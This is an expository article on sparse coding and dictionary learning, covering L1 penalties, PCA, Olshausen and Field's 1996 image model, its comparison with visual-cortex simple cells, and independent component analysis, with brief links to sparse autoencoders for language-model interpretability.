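# Sparse coding and dictionary learning before neural network interpretability

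## The model: data as a sum of a few atoms

Sparse coding describes each data point as a weighted sum of a few elements from a larger collection, called the dictionary, much as a piano chord is a sum of three or four of the piano's eighty-eight notes. Dictionary learning is the harder task of finding the elements from the data alone, like working out the piano's individual notes after hearing only chords.

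Both methods took shape in the 1990s. Signal processing engineers mostly designed their dictionaries by hand, but in 1996 the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field learned one from patches of natural images. Researchers later applied the same mathematics to vectors that represent words, and then to the internals of language models.

Most people today meet these methods through sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, in the hope of splitting that activity into parts a person can understand. It is a modern algorithm for sparse dictionary learning (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also starts from classical sparse coding, with network activity in place of images or audio. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues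 at the AI company Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with about 34 million dictionary elements on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet (2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). On average, fewer than 300 of those elements were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word), which is less than one in 100,000.

### The linear model

A data point x is a list of d numbers. The dictionary D is a matrix with d rows and m columns, and each of its columns d₁, …, dₘ is an atom. The code α is a list of m coefficients, one for each atom. The model is then

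x ≈ Dα = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + αₘdₘ.

The sign ≈ allows for noise and for whatever the atoms miss, which can be substantial. The sums that Templeton and colleagues obtained left up to 35 percent of the variance in the model's activity unexplained.

The support of a code is the set of atoms whose coefficients are nonzero. A code is sparse when its support is small, and k is either the number of nonzero coefficients or a limit set on that number. A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the data has dimensions (m > d). *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) gives a typical case of 256 atoms for image patches of 10 × 10 pixels, so m = 256 and d = 100. The researcher chooses m, and a large m can leave many atoms unused. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, about 65 percent of the atoms never became active in a sample of ten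 million tokens.

People who work on sparse autoencoders call atoms "features" or, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, "concepts". They call the coefficients "feature activations".

Two kinds of data matter here besides images. One is the word embedding, a vector that represents a word. Algorithms such as word2vec and GloVe compute this vector from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text. Words with related meanings get similar vectors, and some relationships between meanings correspond to adding and subtracting vectors.

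An activation is the vector a neural network computes at a given layer for a given input. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token has a vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the vector has 2,304 entries.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested directly whether a sum describes such vectors well. They ran three pictures through an image-recognition network: one of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both together. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures came close to the activation for the third. The same held across ten further examples (p < 10⁻⁵), whereas adding the raw pixels did no better than the baseline (p ≈ 0.88).

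That is modest evidence from a handful of pictures, and Barez and colleagues list cases in language models that a sum of fixed directions describes badly. They regard linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The case for an overcomplete dictionary rests on another conjecture, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

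### Counting and adding up coefficients

A code's sparsity has two standard measures. The L0 count, ‖α‖₀, is the number of nonzero coefficients, and the L1 norm, ‖α‖₁ = |α₁| + … + |αₘ|, is the sum of their absolute values. L0 measures sparsity directly. Many authors call it a norm, but it isn't one, because doubling a code doesn't double the count. L0 also doesn't change when a nonzero coefficient changes slightly, so an algorithm that improves a code by small steps can't use it to choose the next step. The L1 norm does respond to small changes, so it serves as a substitute.

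A small example shows both at work. Take two dimensions and three atoms, each of length one:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

The data point x = (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 d₁ + 1.6 d₂, and it also equals 2 d₃. Since d₃ = 0.6 d₁ + 0.8 d₂, the code (1.2 − 0.6t, 1.6 − 0.8t, t) reproduces x exactly for every number t, so there are infinitely many codes with zero error.

| t | Code | L0 count | L1 norm | Sum of squares |
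|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1.8, 2.4, −1) | 3 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 0 | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 2) | 1 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8, 3) | 3 | 4.4 | 10 |

The L0 count and the L1 norm are both lowest at t = 2, where the code uses only d₃. One way to see why they agree is to picture the code as a walk from the origin to x, with each step along an atom. When the atoms have length one, the L1 norm is the total distance walked. Going 1.2 east and then 1.6 north is a walk of 2.8, while the straight line along d₃ is 2.0, the shortest distance possible. By contrast, the sum of squares, a familiar penalty in statistics, is smallest at t = 1, where the code uses all three atoms.

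The condition on length is necessary because the L1 norm of a code depends on how long the atoms are. If we replace d₃ with an atom half as long, (0.3, 0.4), its coefficient has to double to 4. The L1 norm of the one-atom code is then 4.0, and the two-atom code has the lower norm, 2.8, even though the atoms still point in the same directions. Without a constraint, a learning algorithm could also lengthen the atoms until every coefficient was tiny and the penalty meaningless. Mairal and colleagues prevent this by capping the length of each atom at one. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom.

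With noisy data an exact fit is undesirable, and the usual compromise is to minimise

½‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁,

where the first term measures the squared error and λ sets the price of the coefficients. Mairal and colleagues explain the effect of this L1 penalty by comparing it to a force. It pulls each coefficient toward zero with constant strength λ, however small the coefficient has already become, so a coefficient that does little to reduce the error goes all the way to zero. A squared penalty pulls in proportion to the coefficient and fades as the coefficient shrinks.

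In one dimension, minimising ½(β − a)² + λ|a| gives a = 0 whenever |β| is at most λ, and otherwise moves β toward zero by λ. If the penalty is (λ/2)a² instead, the solution is β/(1 + λ), which is zero only if β is zero. With many overlapping atoms, raising λ in the absolute-value penalty usually makes the code sparser but occasionally makes it denser.

The penalty makes the coefficient too small even when it selects the right atom. In the example, the minimiser is (0, 0, 2 − λ) for any λ below 2, so with λ = 0.1 the coefficient is 1.9 instead of the true value of 2. Sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty have the same defect, called shrinkage, and Barez and colleagues describe several later designs that reduce or avoid it.

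### How principal component analysis differs

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older and much more widely used way to rewrite data as a sum of directions. Shlens (2014) describes the procedure in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*. PCA first finds the direction along which the data varies most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the directions already chosen. In d dimensions it finds at most d directions, because no more can be mutually perpendicular. The directions are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, so they can all be computed together with a standard calculation, and they are unique apart from their signs unless two variances are equal.

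This suits many purposes. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, apply the method to nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. The first direction accounts for 78.8 percent of the variance and reflects overall size. The second accounts for 16.7 percent and contrasts length with height and width. Two numbers per tooth replace nine with little loss, and no other pair of directions would leave a smaller squared error.

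PCA describes every data point with the same few directions, whereas a sparse code lets each point have its own few atoms out of many. For example, the data might come from the three atoms above, with one atom per point, all three equally often, and coefficients that average zero and have the same spread. PCA can return only two directions, which are (0.6, 0.8), with two thirds of the variance, and (−0.8, 0.6), with one third. The first is d₃, but the second matches none of the atoms, and a point that consists of d₁ alone needs both directions, with coefficients 0.6 and −0.8. The first direction matches d₃ only because d₁ and d₂ contribute equally to the data. If d₁ appeared more often than d₂, that direction would move away from d₃.

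Variance can also reflect something other than the structure of interest. Mairal and colleagues computed the principal components of 400,000 patches of natural images and got patterns like sine waves. They got much the same patterns from patches of a hand-drawn picture of a tiger. The waves result from how patches are collected. Because patches come from arbitrary positions in a picture, the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance and direction between them, and any data with that property has principal components close to sine waves.

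PCA has a mixed record on language models. Barez and colleagues report a benchmark in which it did worse than most methods, including sparse autoencoders, at detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour. It did better than sparse autoencoders in some tests of locating where a model holds information.

What sparse coding gives up in exchange for its flexibility is the easy calculation and the near-guarantee of a single answer.

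### Four separate questions

In the example, the dictionary was known and the possible codes lay along a line short enough to check by hand. Real problems are not this simple, and they raise four questions that are easy to confuse.

When the dictionary is known, finding the code by trying every support is impractical beyond small cases, because 256 atoms allow about 8.8 billion supports of size five. Finding the code is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. Practical methods pick atoms greedily or minimise the L1 penalty, while a sparse autoencoder trains an encoder to compute a code in a single pass.

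A point can have several equally sparse codes. Take the point (1, 1) with the same three atoms. No single atom can produce it, but any pair can. It equals d₁ + d₂, 0.25 d₁ + 1.25 d₃, and (with rounding) 1.67 d₃ − 0.33 d₂. The three codes have the same L0 count. The L1 norm is lowest for 0.25 d₁ + 1.25 d₃, at 1.5 against 2.0 for each of the others, but this doesn't show that d₁ and d₃ produced the point, because d₁ and d₂ could have produced the same data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* notes that several sparse codes can represent an observation equally well even when the dictionary is fixed, and Mairal and colleagues advise caution in using a code to represent a signal for this reason. Whether a code is unique depends on how sparse it is and how close the atoms are to one another.

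The dictionary D can be learned along with the codes, usually by minimising the sum of ½‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁ over all data points, where each point x has its own code α and all points share D. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026) points out that without the sparsity requirement, infinitely many pairs of dictionary and codes fit the data. For example, if the atoms are the coordinate axes, every data point is its own code, so the fit is exact but reveals nothing about the data. Even with the requirement, reordering the atoms or flipping their signs, along with the same changes to their coefficients, leaves the fit unchanged, so a dictionary of three atoms has 48 equivalent versions. Proof or experiment is needed to show that the atoms are, apart from order and sign, the ones that generated the data, because a low error does not establish this.

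The formulas above don't show whether an atom means something. Klindt and colleagues treat assessing interpretability as a separate step, because nobody knows the true variables behind a network's activations and so can't check a code against them.

Templeton and colleagues tested whether an atom's concept is reliably present in the text when the atom is active, and whether changing the atom's coefficient changes the model's behaviour in a way that fits the concept. For the first test, they had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well passages matched the concepts of four atoms, including one that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The ratings ran from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They picked these four atoms because their interpretations were straightforward, so we can't generalize from those ratings to the rest of the dictionary.

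## Sparse coding of natural images

### What simple cells respond to

Olshausen and Field tried to explain the measured receptive fields of simple cells with the dictionary they learned in 1996. Simple cells are neurons in the primary visual cortex, or V1, where the cortex begins to process what the eyes see. A simple cell's receptive field is a map of where light makes the cell fire more and where light makes it fire less. These fields are localized, meaning that each covers a small part of the scene. They are oriented, with light and dark bars at a particular angle. They are also bandpass, meaning that the bars have a particular width and the cell responds little to much finer or coarser detail. A Gabor function, a wave that fades out under a bell-shaped curve, describes most of these fields well.

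Several groups had tried to derive such fields from the statistics of images, using learning rules that amount to principal component analysis (PCA). They got the wave patterns described in the previous section, which stretch across the whole patch and mostly don't resemble the receptive fields of any known cells. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, computed all 64 components of 8 × 8 patches and noted why PCA can't produce such fields. Any image is a sum of waves, and an edge appears where the crests of waves of many widths line up. If we shift the waves at random, the edges vanish but the correlations between pairs of pixels stay the same. PCA uses only those correlations, so images with and without edges give components that look identical.

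A companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996), demonstrates the same limit with a two-tone picture of squiggly lines. Olshausen and Field synthesised one image to match the picture's statistics for all pairs of pixels within a radius of 8 pixels, and it had no lines in it. They matched another to the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks, and short oriented strokes reappeared. A method for finding oriented bars therefore has to use more than pairwise correlations.

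### Efficient coding

Natural images are redundant, since one part of a scene gives clues to the rest. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow had suggested that an efficient sensory code would split an image into statistically independent elements, a goal that goes beyond removing pairwise correlations. Atick (1992) reports that efficient coding had already predicted how the retina processes images in space, time and colour.

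The link from independence to sparseness runs through entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is. For any code,

H(α₁, …, αₘ) ≤ H(α₁) + … + H(αₘ),

with equality only when the coefficients are independent. If the code preserves the information in the image, the left side can't fall. Lowering the separate entropies on the right then brings the two sides closer together and makes the coefficients less dependent on one another. For a given variance, a Gaussian distribution has the highest entropy possible. A distribution with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails has less, and a coefficient with that distribution is nearly always close to zero and occasionally large.

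Many low-entropy codes are possible. Choosing a sparse one relies on the conjecture that any given natural image can be described with a few descriptors from a large set. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, had contrasted this idea with "compact" coding, the strategy of PCA, which represents images with as few cells as possible. Field's sparse distributed code doesn't reduce the number of cells. All cells are equally likely to respond across the whole range of images, but each has a low probability of responding to any single image.

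Field measured sparseness by kurtosis, a statistic based on the fourth power of the responses. On the usual scale, it is zero for a Gaussian and grows as the peak sharpens and the tails get heavier. Across 55 natural scenes, kurtosis was highest when the bandwidths of the code matched those of cortical cells. This showed that cell-like filters give sparse responses, but left open whether a search for sparse responses, with no filters specified in advance, would produce them.

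### The 1996 algorithm

Olshausen and Field set up that search as a minimisation. In the notation of the previous section, and up to constant factors, the cost of a patch x is

E = ½‖x − Dα‖² + λ Σᵢ S(αᵢ/σ),

where S is a sparseness cost and σ sets the scale on which a coefficient counts as large. They tried three forms of S(u): the absolute value of u, log(1 + u²) and −exp(−u²). The first is the L1 penalty. All three charge less for activity concentrated in one coefficient than for the same activity spread over two, whereas a squared penalty can't tell the difference:

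| S(u) | Cost of the code (1, 1) | Cost of the code (1.41, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of u | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| log(1 + u²) | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| −exp(−u²) | −0.74 | −1.14 |
| u², for comparison | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The three forms gave qualitatively similar results, and the main experiment used log(1 + u²). Near zero this penalty is approximately u², so most coefficients end up tiny instead of exactly zero.

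The algorithm has two loops. The inner loop holds the dictionary fixed and lets the coefficients for one patch settle to a minimum of E. Each coefficient changes at the rate

dαᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼαⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(αᵢ/σ).

Here bᵢ is the inner product of atom i with the patch, Cᵢⱼ is the inner product of atoms i and j, and S′ is the slope of S. The first term raises the coefficients of atoms that resemble the patch, the second subtracts what the current code accounts for, and the third pulls each coefficient toward zero.

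With the three atoms of the previous section, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the point x = (1.2, 1.6), the first atom matches the point fairly well, with b₁ = 1.2. But when the third atom has a coefficient of 2, its overlap of 0.6 with the first atom contributes −0.6 × 2 = −1.2. This cancels b₁, so the first coefficient does not increase. Neurons could compute this sum by inhibiting one another in proportion to how much their patterns overlap. In the simulation, Olshausen and Field used conjugate gradients, a standard numerical method, and stopped when E changed by less than 1 percent.

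The outer loop adjusts the atoms. After a batch of patches, each atom moves by

Δdᵢ = η ⟨αᵢ (x − Dα)⟩,

where the angle brackets denote an average over the batch and η is a small step size. The vector x − Dα is the part of the patch that the code failed to reproduce. If the same leftover pattern keeps turning up when atom i has a positive coefficient, the rule adds a little of that pattern to the atom. When the coefficient is negative, it subtracts it. An atom whose coefficient is zero doesn't change.

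Like the L1 penalty, this sparsity penalty works only if something keeps the atoms from lengthening. Olshausen and Field adjusted the length of each atom during training so that all the coefficients kept the same variance. If a coefficient varied too little, they shortened its atom, which forced the coefficient to grow. This gain control also prevents the model from using only a few atoms.

### Known sources first, then photographs

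Before turning to photographs, Olshausen and Field ran the algorithm on three artificial datasets whose components they knew. They built the images in one set from a few active pixels, in another from a few gratings that filled the patch, and in the last from a few overlapping Gabor functions. Starting from random atoms, the algorithm recovered the correct components in each case. This rules out a built-in preference for localized, oriented bars as the explanation for its later results on photographs.

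The photographs were ten 512 × 512-pixel images of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Coarse patterns of light and dark account for most of the variance in such images, so minimizing squared error would mostly mean fitting those patterns. Olshausen and Field corrected for this by whitening the images with a filter that boosts fine detail until all scales carry roughly equal variance. They also damped the very finest detail, where the square grid of pixels creates artefacts.

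They trained 192 atoms on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, updating the atoms after every 100 patches. The dictionary stabilised after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches. The dictionary wasn't overcomplete relative to the 256 pixels in a patch, though the damping leaves each patch with fewer effective dimensions than pixels.

Nearly all the atoms were localized, oriented and tuned to a particular scale, but a few captured coarse patterns and spread over the patch. Together, the atoms covered the range of positions, angles and scales. Each coefficient also depends on the other atoms, so an atom is not exactly a receptive field. Olshausen and Field therefore mapped the receptive fields as a physiologist might, by presenting single spots at every position and recording each coefficient. The maps had much the same form as the atoms.

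| Measure | Learned dictionary | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average bandwidth | 1.1 octaves | about 1.5 in simple cells |
| Average length ÷ width | 1.3 | about 2 in simple cells |
| Entropy of a coefficient | 4.0 bits | 4.6 with random atoms |
| Kurtosis of the coefficients | 20 | 7.0 with random atoms |

An octave is a doubling of frequency, so the learned atoms responded to a somewhat narrower range of bar widths than the cells do. The atoms were also shorter relative to their width. The paper calls these figures "reasonably similar" to those measured in the cells, which seems fair for averages with standard deviations of 0.5.

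The last row of the table shows that even random atoms, which have nothing to do with the structure of photographs, gave coefficients with a kurtosis of 7.0, well above the Gaussian value of zero. This is because the inner loop pushes coefficients toward zero with any dictionary. Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, measured this effect in a later version of the same model. The kurtosis rose from 6.6, when they took the inner product of each receptive field with the patches, to 197.3 after the coefficients had competed and settled. A heavy-tailed histogram is thus weak evidence that a dictionary fits its data. The rise from 7.0 to 20 is better evidence, because Olshausen and Field used the same λ and σ in both cases and changed only the atoms.

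### The cost as a statement of probability

The cost function can also be derived from assumptions about how images arise. Olshausen and Field credit George Harpur with pointing this out. Suppose that each patch is Dα plus Gaussian noise with variance s², and that every coefficient comes independently from a distribution proportional to exp(−βS(αᵢ/σ)). By Bayes's rule, the probability of a code given the patch is proportional to

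exp(−‖x − Dα‖²/2s²) × Πᵢ exp(−βS(αᵢ/σ)).

Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by s² gives ½‖x − Dα‖² + s²β Σᵢ S(αᵢ/σ), which is the cost E with λ = s²β. The inner loop therefore finds the most probable code. The sparseness cost is the negative logarithm of the prior, the distribution assumed for the coefficients before seeing the patch. Since λ is proportional to s², it should rise with the noise.

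Each choice of S now corresponds to a prior distribution over the coefficients. The absolute value corresponds to a Laplacian distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. The form log(1 + u²) corresponds to a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. A squared penalty corresponds to a Gaussian. It fails because, if both the coefficients and the noise are Gaussian, the model's images are Gaussian too, and a Gaussian model can describe only pairwise correlations. Exact zeros appear under the Laplacian prior because the algorithm returns only the most probable code. The prior itself doesn't imply that most coefficients are exactly zero.

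Under the same reading, the goal of learning is to make the observed images as probable as possible. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, recast the algorithm in this maximum-likelihood form. The probability of a patch under a dictionary is an integral over every code that might have produced it. As Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) explain in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, the 1996 rule replaces that integral with the integrand's value at the best code and ignores how many nearby codes fit almost as well. The rule needs the gain control because longer atoms leave the coefficients less room to vary without spoiling the fit, and the value at the best code doesn't reflect this loss. Lewicki and Olshausen instead approximated the integral with a Gaussian around the best code. Their learning rule has the 1996 update as its first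 term and a second term that limits the atoms' lengths, so it needs no separate rescaling.

Probabilities also make it possible to compare dictionaries, since the more probable a dictionary makes the images, the fewer bits it takes to store them. For 8 × 8 patches at a precision of about 7.8 bits per pixel, Lewicki and Olshausen estimated that a learned dictionary of 64 atoms needed 4.69 bits per pixel, compared with 5.43 for PCA, 5.48 for a Fourier basis of plain waves, and about 5.6 for a standard family of wavelets. On artificial images made of independent pixels, the dictionary learned from photographs did much worse than the other three, as one would expect if it had captured something specific to natural scenes.

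### The case for an overcomplete dictionary

Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied dictionaries with more atoms than the input has effective dimensions. The atoms in such a dictionary overlap and can substitute for one another, and a sparse code uses only those needed to represent a given input. As a result, each unit's response is no longer a fixed weighted sum of the pixels.

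In the three-atom dictionary, for example, the exact code with the lowest L1 norm for the point (1.2, 0) is (1.2, 0, 0), so the first atom has a coefficient of 1.2. For (1.2, 1.6), the best code is (0, 0, 2), so the first atom has a coefficient of 0. Its inner product with the input is 1.2 in both cases, because the inputs differ only in the second coordinate, where the first atom has a zero. In a cell, the equivalent would be a response that disappears when something is added to the stimulus outside the cell's own pattern, because another cell's pattern now matches the whole stimulus better.

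Olshausen and Field proposed that this competition might explain the mild nonlinearities that physiologists observe in simple cells, and that it predicts how cells should interact when an animal views natural scenes. Some recordings are consistent with this proposal. In *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons*, Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) cite experiments in which inhibitory connections between neurons made cortical responses to natural images sparser and less correlated as the stimulus covered more of the visual field.

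The anatomy of V1 is another reason to study overcomplete codes. Rehn and Sommer quote an estimate that about 100,000 V1 neurons analyse the signals from a 14 × 14 array of input fibres, a ratio of roughly 500 to 1. All the simulations discussed here use far lower ratios, and Rehn and Sommer's had three times as many units as inputs.

The larger dictionary, however, coded images less efficiently. When Lewicki and Olshausen doubled the number of atoms from 64 to 128, the estimated code length rose from 4.69 to 6.28 bits per pixel. In principle, extra atoms allow a closer approximation to the distribution of the data, as Lewicki and Sejnowski point out in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*. Lewicki and Olshausen suspected the problem was the prior, which treats coefficients as independent, an assumption that becomes less accurate as more atoms overlap. The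 result counts against that particular model more than against overcompleteness itself, but it means the argument for extra atoms in V1 couldn't rest on saving bits.

### How good is the match with the cortex?

The averages in the 1996 paper don't show how much real cells vary. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, mapped receptive fields in macaque monkeys and kept 70 cells whose recordings showed no sign of eye movement. For each cell, Ringach fitted a Gabor function and calculated how many cycles of its wave fit into the width and the length of its envelope. Round blobs have low values on both measures, and fields with many stripes have high values. The fields from a sparse coding model mostly had too many stripes, and hardly any were blobs, though blob-like fields are common in monkeys. Independent component analysis, a related method, matched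 the real fields no better.

Lewicki and Olshausen also found that their learned atoms were concentrated at the highest spatial frequencies, while most recorded cells respond best to low or middle ones. They suggested that electrodes may miss many of the cells tuned to fine detail, or that still images are the wrong training data. Ringach was similarly cautious about rejecting the theory, because the predicted shapes depend on which images the researcher uses, how they are filtered and which algorithm learns the atoms, and nobody had explored those choices thoroughly.

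Rehn and Sommer attributed the missing shapes to the sparseness penalty. The 1996 penalty limits how active the units are on average. They replaced it with an L0 penalty, which counts the units that are active at all, and used a network of on-off units to search approximately for the best set. Trained on whitened 16 × 16 patches, this network produced blobs, edge detectors and fields with many stripes, in proportions close to those in the monkey. Their explanation is that when fewer units are active per patch, each field specialises in a small set of closely related inputs. They chose the sparseness strength that brought the fields closest to the monkey data, which makes the agreement a little less impressive. But they tuned the older model the same way, and it still produced a narrow range of edge detectors.

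A different objection is that neurons might be unable to run the algorithm. To update one connection, the 1996 rule uses the reconstruction Dα, which depends on the activity and the connections of every other unit. A synapse is unlikely to have access to any of that. Zylberberg and colleagues built a network of spiking neurons in which every change depends only on quantities available at the connection or in the cell itself. If nᵢ is the number of spikes from unit i and xₖ is the brightness of pixel k, the connection Qᵢₖ between them changes by

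ΔQᵢₖ = β nᵢ (xₖ − nᵢQᵢₖ),

where β is now a learning rate. The 1996 rule would subtract the contributions of all units inside the brackets, and this one subtracts only the unit's own. Two further rules make up for the difference. One strengthens the inhibition between units that fire together more often than chance would predict, and the other adjusts each unit's threshold so that it averages 0.05 spikes per image. When units fire rarely and independently, the contributions of the others nearly average out, and Zylberberg and colleagues proved that the local rule then approximates the 1996 one. With 1,536 units and 16 × 16 patches, the network learned the same three kinds of field as Rehn and Sommer's.

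So a cortex could learn such a code, but the direct evidence that Zylberberg and colleagues review is mixed on whether it does. Some experiments find sparse activity in the cortex, others find dense activity, and there is no agreed standard for what counts as sparse. The cells may also be more complicated than the fields in this comparison. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* cites recordings from awake macaques in which many neurons in the upper layer of V1 responded selectively to specific complex patterns, which a Gabor function doesn't describe.

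Even a perfect match between the shapes of model and measured receptive fields would not single out sparse coding as the explanation. Rehn and Sommer list other objectives that produce fields like those of simple cells, including codes that tolerate changes in position and size, and codes whose outputs change slowly as a scene moves. They suggest looking at how cells combine their inputs. The 1996 model subtracts a neighbour's activity from the signal arriving from the eye, while theirs multiplies the two signals. More realistic versions of the two networks could yield predictions for physiologists to test.

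## Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) learns a dictionary by making the coefficients as statistically independent as possible. Olshausen and Field instead looked for coefficients that are nearly always close to zero. The two methods learn similar atoms from photographs, and under certain conditions they are the same calculation.

### Separating mixed signals

The usual way to introduce ICA is the cocktail party problem. Two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone picks up a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on how far away the speakers are. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, write the recordings as

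x = As,

where x lists the d recordings at one moment, s lists the d sources, and A is a square matrix of weights called the mixing matrix. In the terms of the earlier sections, A is a dictionary with as many atoms as dimensions, and s is the code. If we knew A, we could invert it and compute the sources. Blind source separation is the task of finding both A and s from the recordings alone.

The recordings alone cannot determine A, because for every invertible A there is some set of sources that fits them. ICA therefore assumes that the sources are independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the others. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Suppose a pair of sources is equally likely to be (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The two are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is nonzero, the other must be zero.

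Hyvärinen and Oja describe an experiment in which the researchers knew several of the sources. They recorded a person's brain activity with 122 magnetic sensors while the person blinked, moved their eyes and clenched their teeth, with a digital watch placed a metre away. ICA returned separate components for the jaw muscles, the blinks, the eye movements, the heartbeat and the watch.

### Why Gaussian sources can't be separated

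The correlations between the recordings narrow down the possible mixing matrices. Let C = EΛEᵀ be the covariance matrix of x, where E holds its eigenvectors and Λ its eigenvalues. The transformed data x̃ = EΛ^(−1/2)Eᵀx has uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1. This step, called whitening, turns the mixing matrix into a new matrix Ã, with x̃ = Ãs. If we choose units in which every source has variance 1, the covariance of x̃ is ÃÃᵀ. Since whitening made that covariance the identity matrix, Ã must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

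An arbitrary d × d matrix has d² free parameters and a rotation has only d(d − 1)/2, so whitening determines slightly more than half of the unknowns. In two dimensions, a single angle remains. We can't find this angle from correlations, because white data stays white however we rotate it.

If the sources are Gaussian, no statistic can identify which rotation of them produced the recordings, even with unlimited data. The joint density of two independent Gaussian sources with variance 1 is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so every rotation of the sources has the same distribution.

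Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, proved that if at most one source is Gaussian, the mixing matrix A is unique apart from the order and scale of its columns. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* notes that the proof uses the Darmois-Skitovitch theorem, which states that if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, then any variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian.

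Suppose that two different rotations of the white data both give independent sources. Each source in the second set is a weighted sum of the sources in the first, and the weights form a rotation matrix. If this matrix does more than reorder the sources and flip their signs, at least two of its columns have more than one nonzero entry. By the theorem, the sources in the first set that correspond to those columns are Gaussian, but Comon's condition rules out having two Gaussian sources.

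As in any learned dictionary, the data do not determine the order, sign or scale of the atoms. ICA can separate two voices, but it cannot recover how loud each speaker was because the scale is undetermined.

Full independence is a strong assumption for real data. In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) worked out how far it can be relaxed. They require only that knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of any other. Two sources that tend to have large magnitudes at the same time can satisfy this condition, provided that their signs remain unpredictable. A is still unique for almost all sources that meet the condition, but generally not if the condition fails for even one pair. Under this weaker condition, it is no longer enough for the sources to be non-Gaussian. For example, a method that relies on fourth-order statistics such as kurtosis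 needs every source to have a different kurtosis.

### Finding the angle with kurtosis

Take two independent sources with Laplace distributions and variance 1. Each has an excess kurtosis of 3, on the scale where a Gaussian scores zero. After whitening, any direction we might try gives a mixture

y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ,

where θ is the angle from the first source. The kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by a constant c multiplies its kurtosis by c⁴. The excess kurtosis of y is therefore 3(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

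| Angle θ | Variance of y | Excess kurtosis, Laplace sources | Excess kurtosis, Gaussian sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (first source) | 1 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 15° | 1 | 2.63 | 0 |
| 30° | 1 | 1.88 | 0 |
| 45° | 1 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 90° (second source) | 1 | 3.00 | 0 |

The variance is the same at every angle, so PCA cannot identify the sources. The kurtosis is highest at the two sources and lowest halfway between them. This is related to the central limit theorem, as a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. The effect is stronger with more sources, and an equal mixture of 100 Laplace sources has an excess kurtosis of only 0.03. ICA can therefore search for sources in the least Gaussian directions.

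Sources can also have negative kurtosis. The kurtosis of a uniform distribution, which is flat and has no tails, is −1.2, and mixing raises it toward zero. ICA therefore maximises the absolute value of the kurtosis or some other measure of distance from a Gaussian.

Kurtosis is sensitive to outliers because it raises every value to the fourth power. In a sample of 1,000 values, a single value of 10 adds 10 to the estimated fourth moment, more than three times the excess kurtosis of a Laplace source. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend measures that grow more slowly, such as the average of log cosh y.

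### FastICA and infomax

FastICA, the algorithm that Hyvärinen and Oja developed, looks for a unit vector w such that wᵀx is as far from Gaussian as possible, where x is now the whitened data. It starts from a random w and repeats

w ← E{x g(wᵀx)} − E{g′(wᵀx)} w,

rescaling w to length one after each step. E{ } denotes an average over the data, and g is the slope of the chosen measure, which is tanh for log cosh. The algorithm stops when w no longer changes direction.

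The update has no step size to choose, and it is easiest to follow with kurtosis as the measure, so that g(u) = u³. For two Laplace sources, if w mixes them with weights cos θ and sin θ, one step replaces the weights with 3 cos³θ and 3 sin³θ. The larger weight quickly dominates. If θ starts at 30 degrees, it falls to 10.9 degrees after one step, 0.4 after two and about 0.00002 after three.

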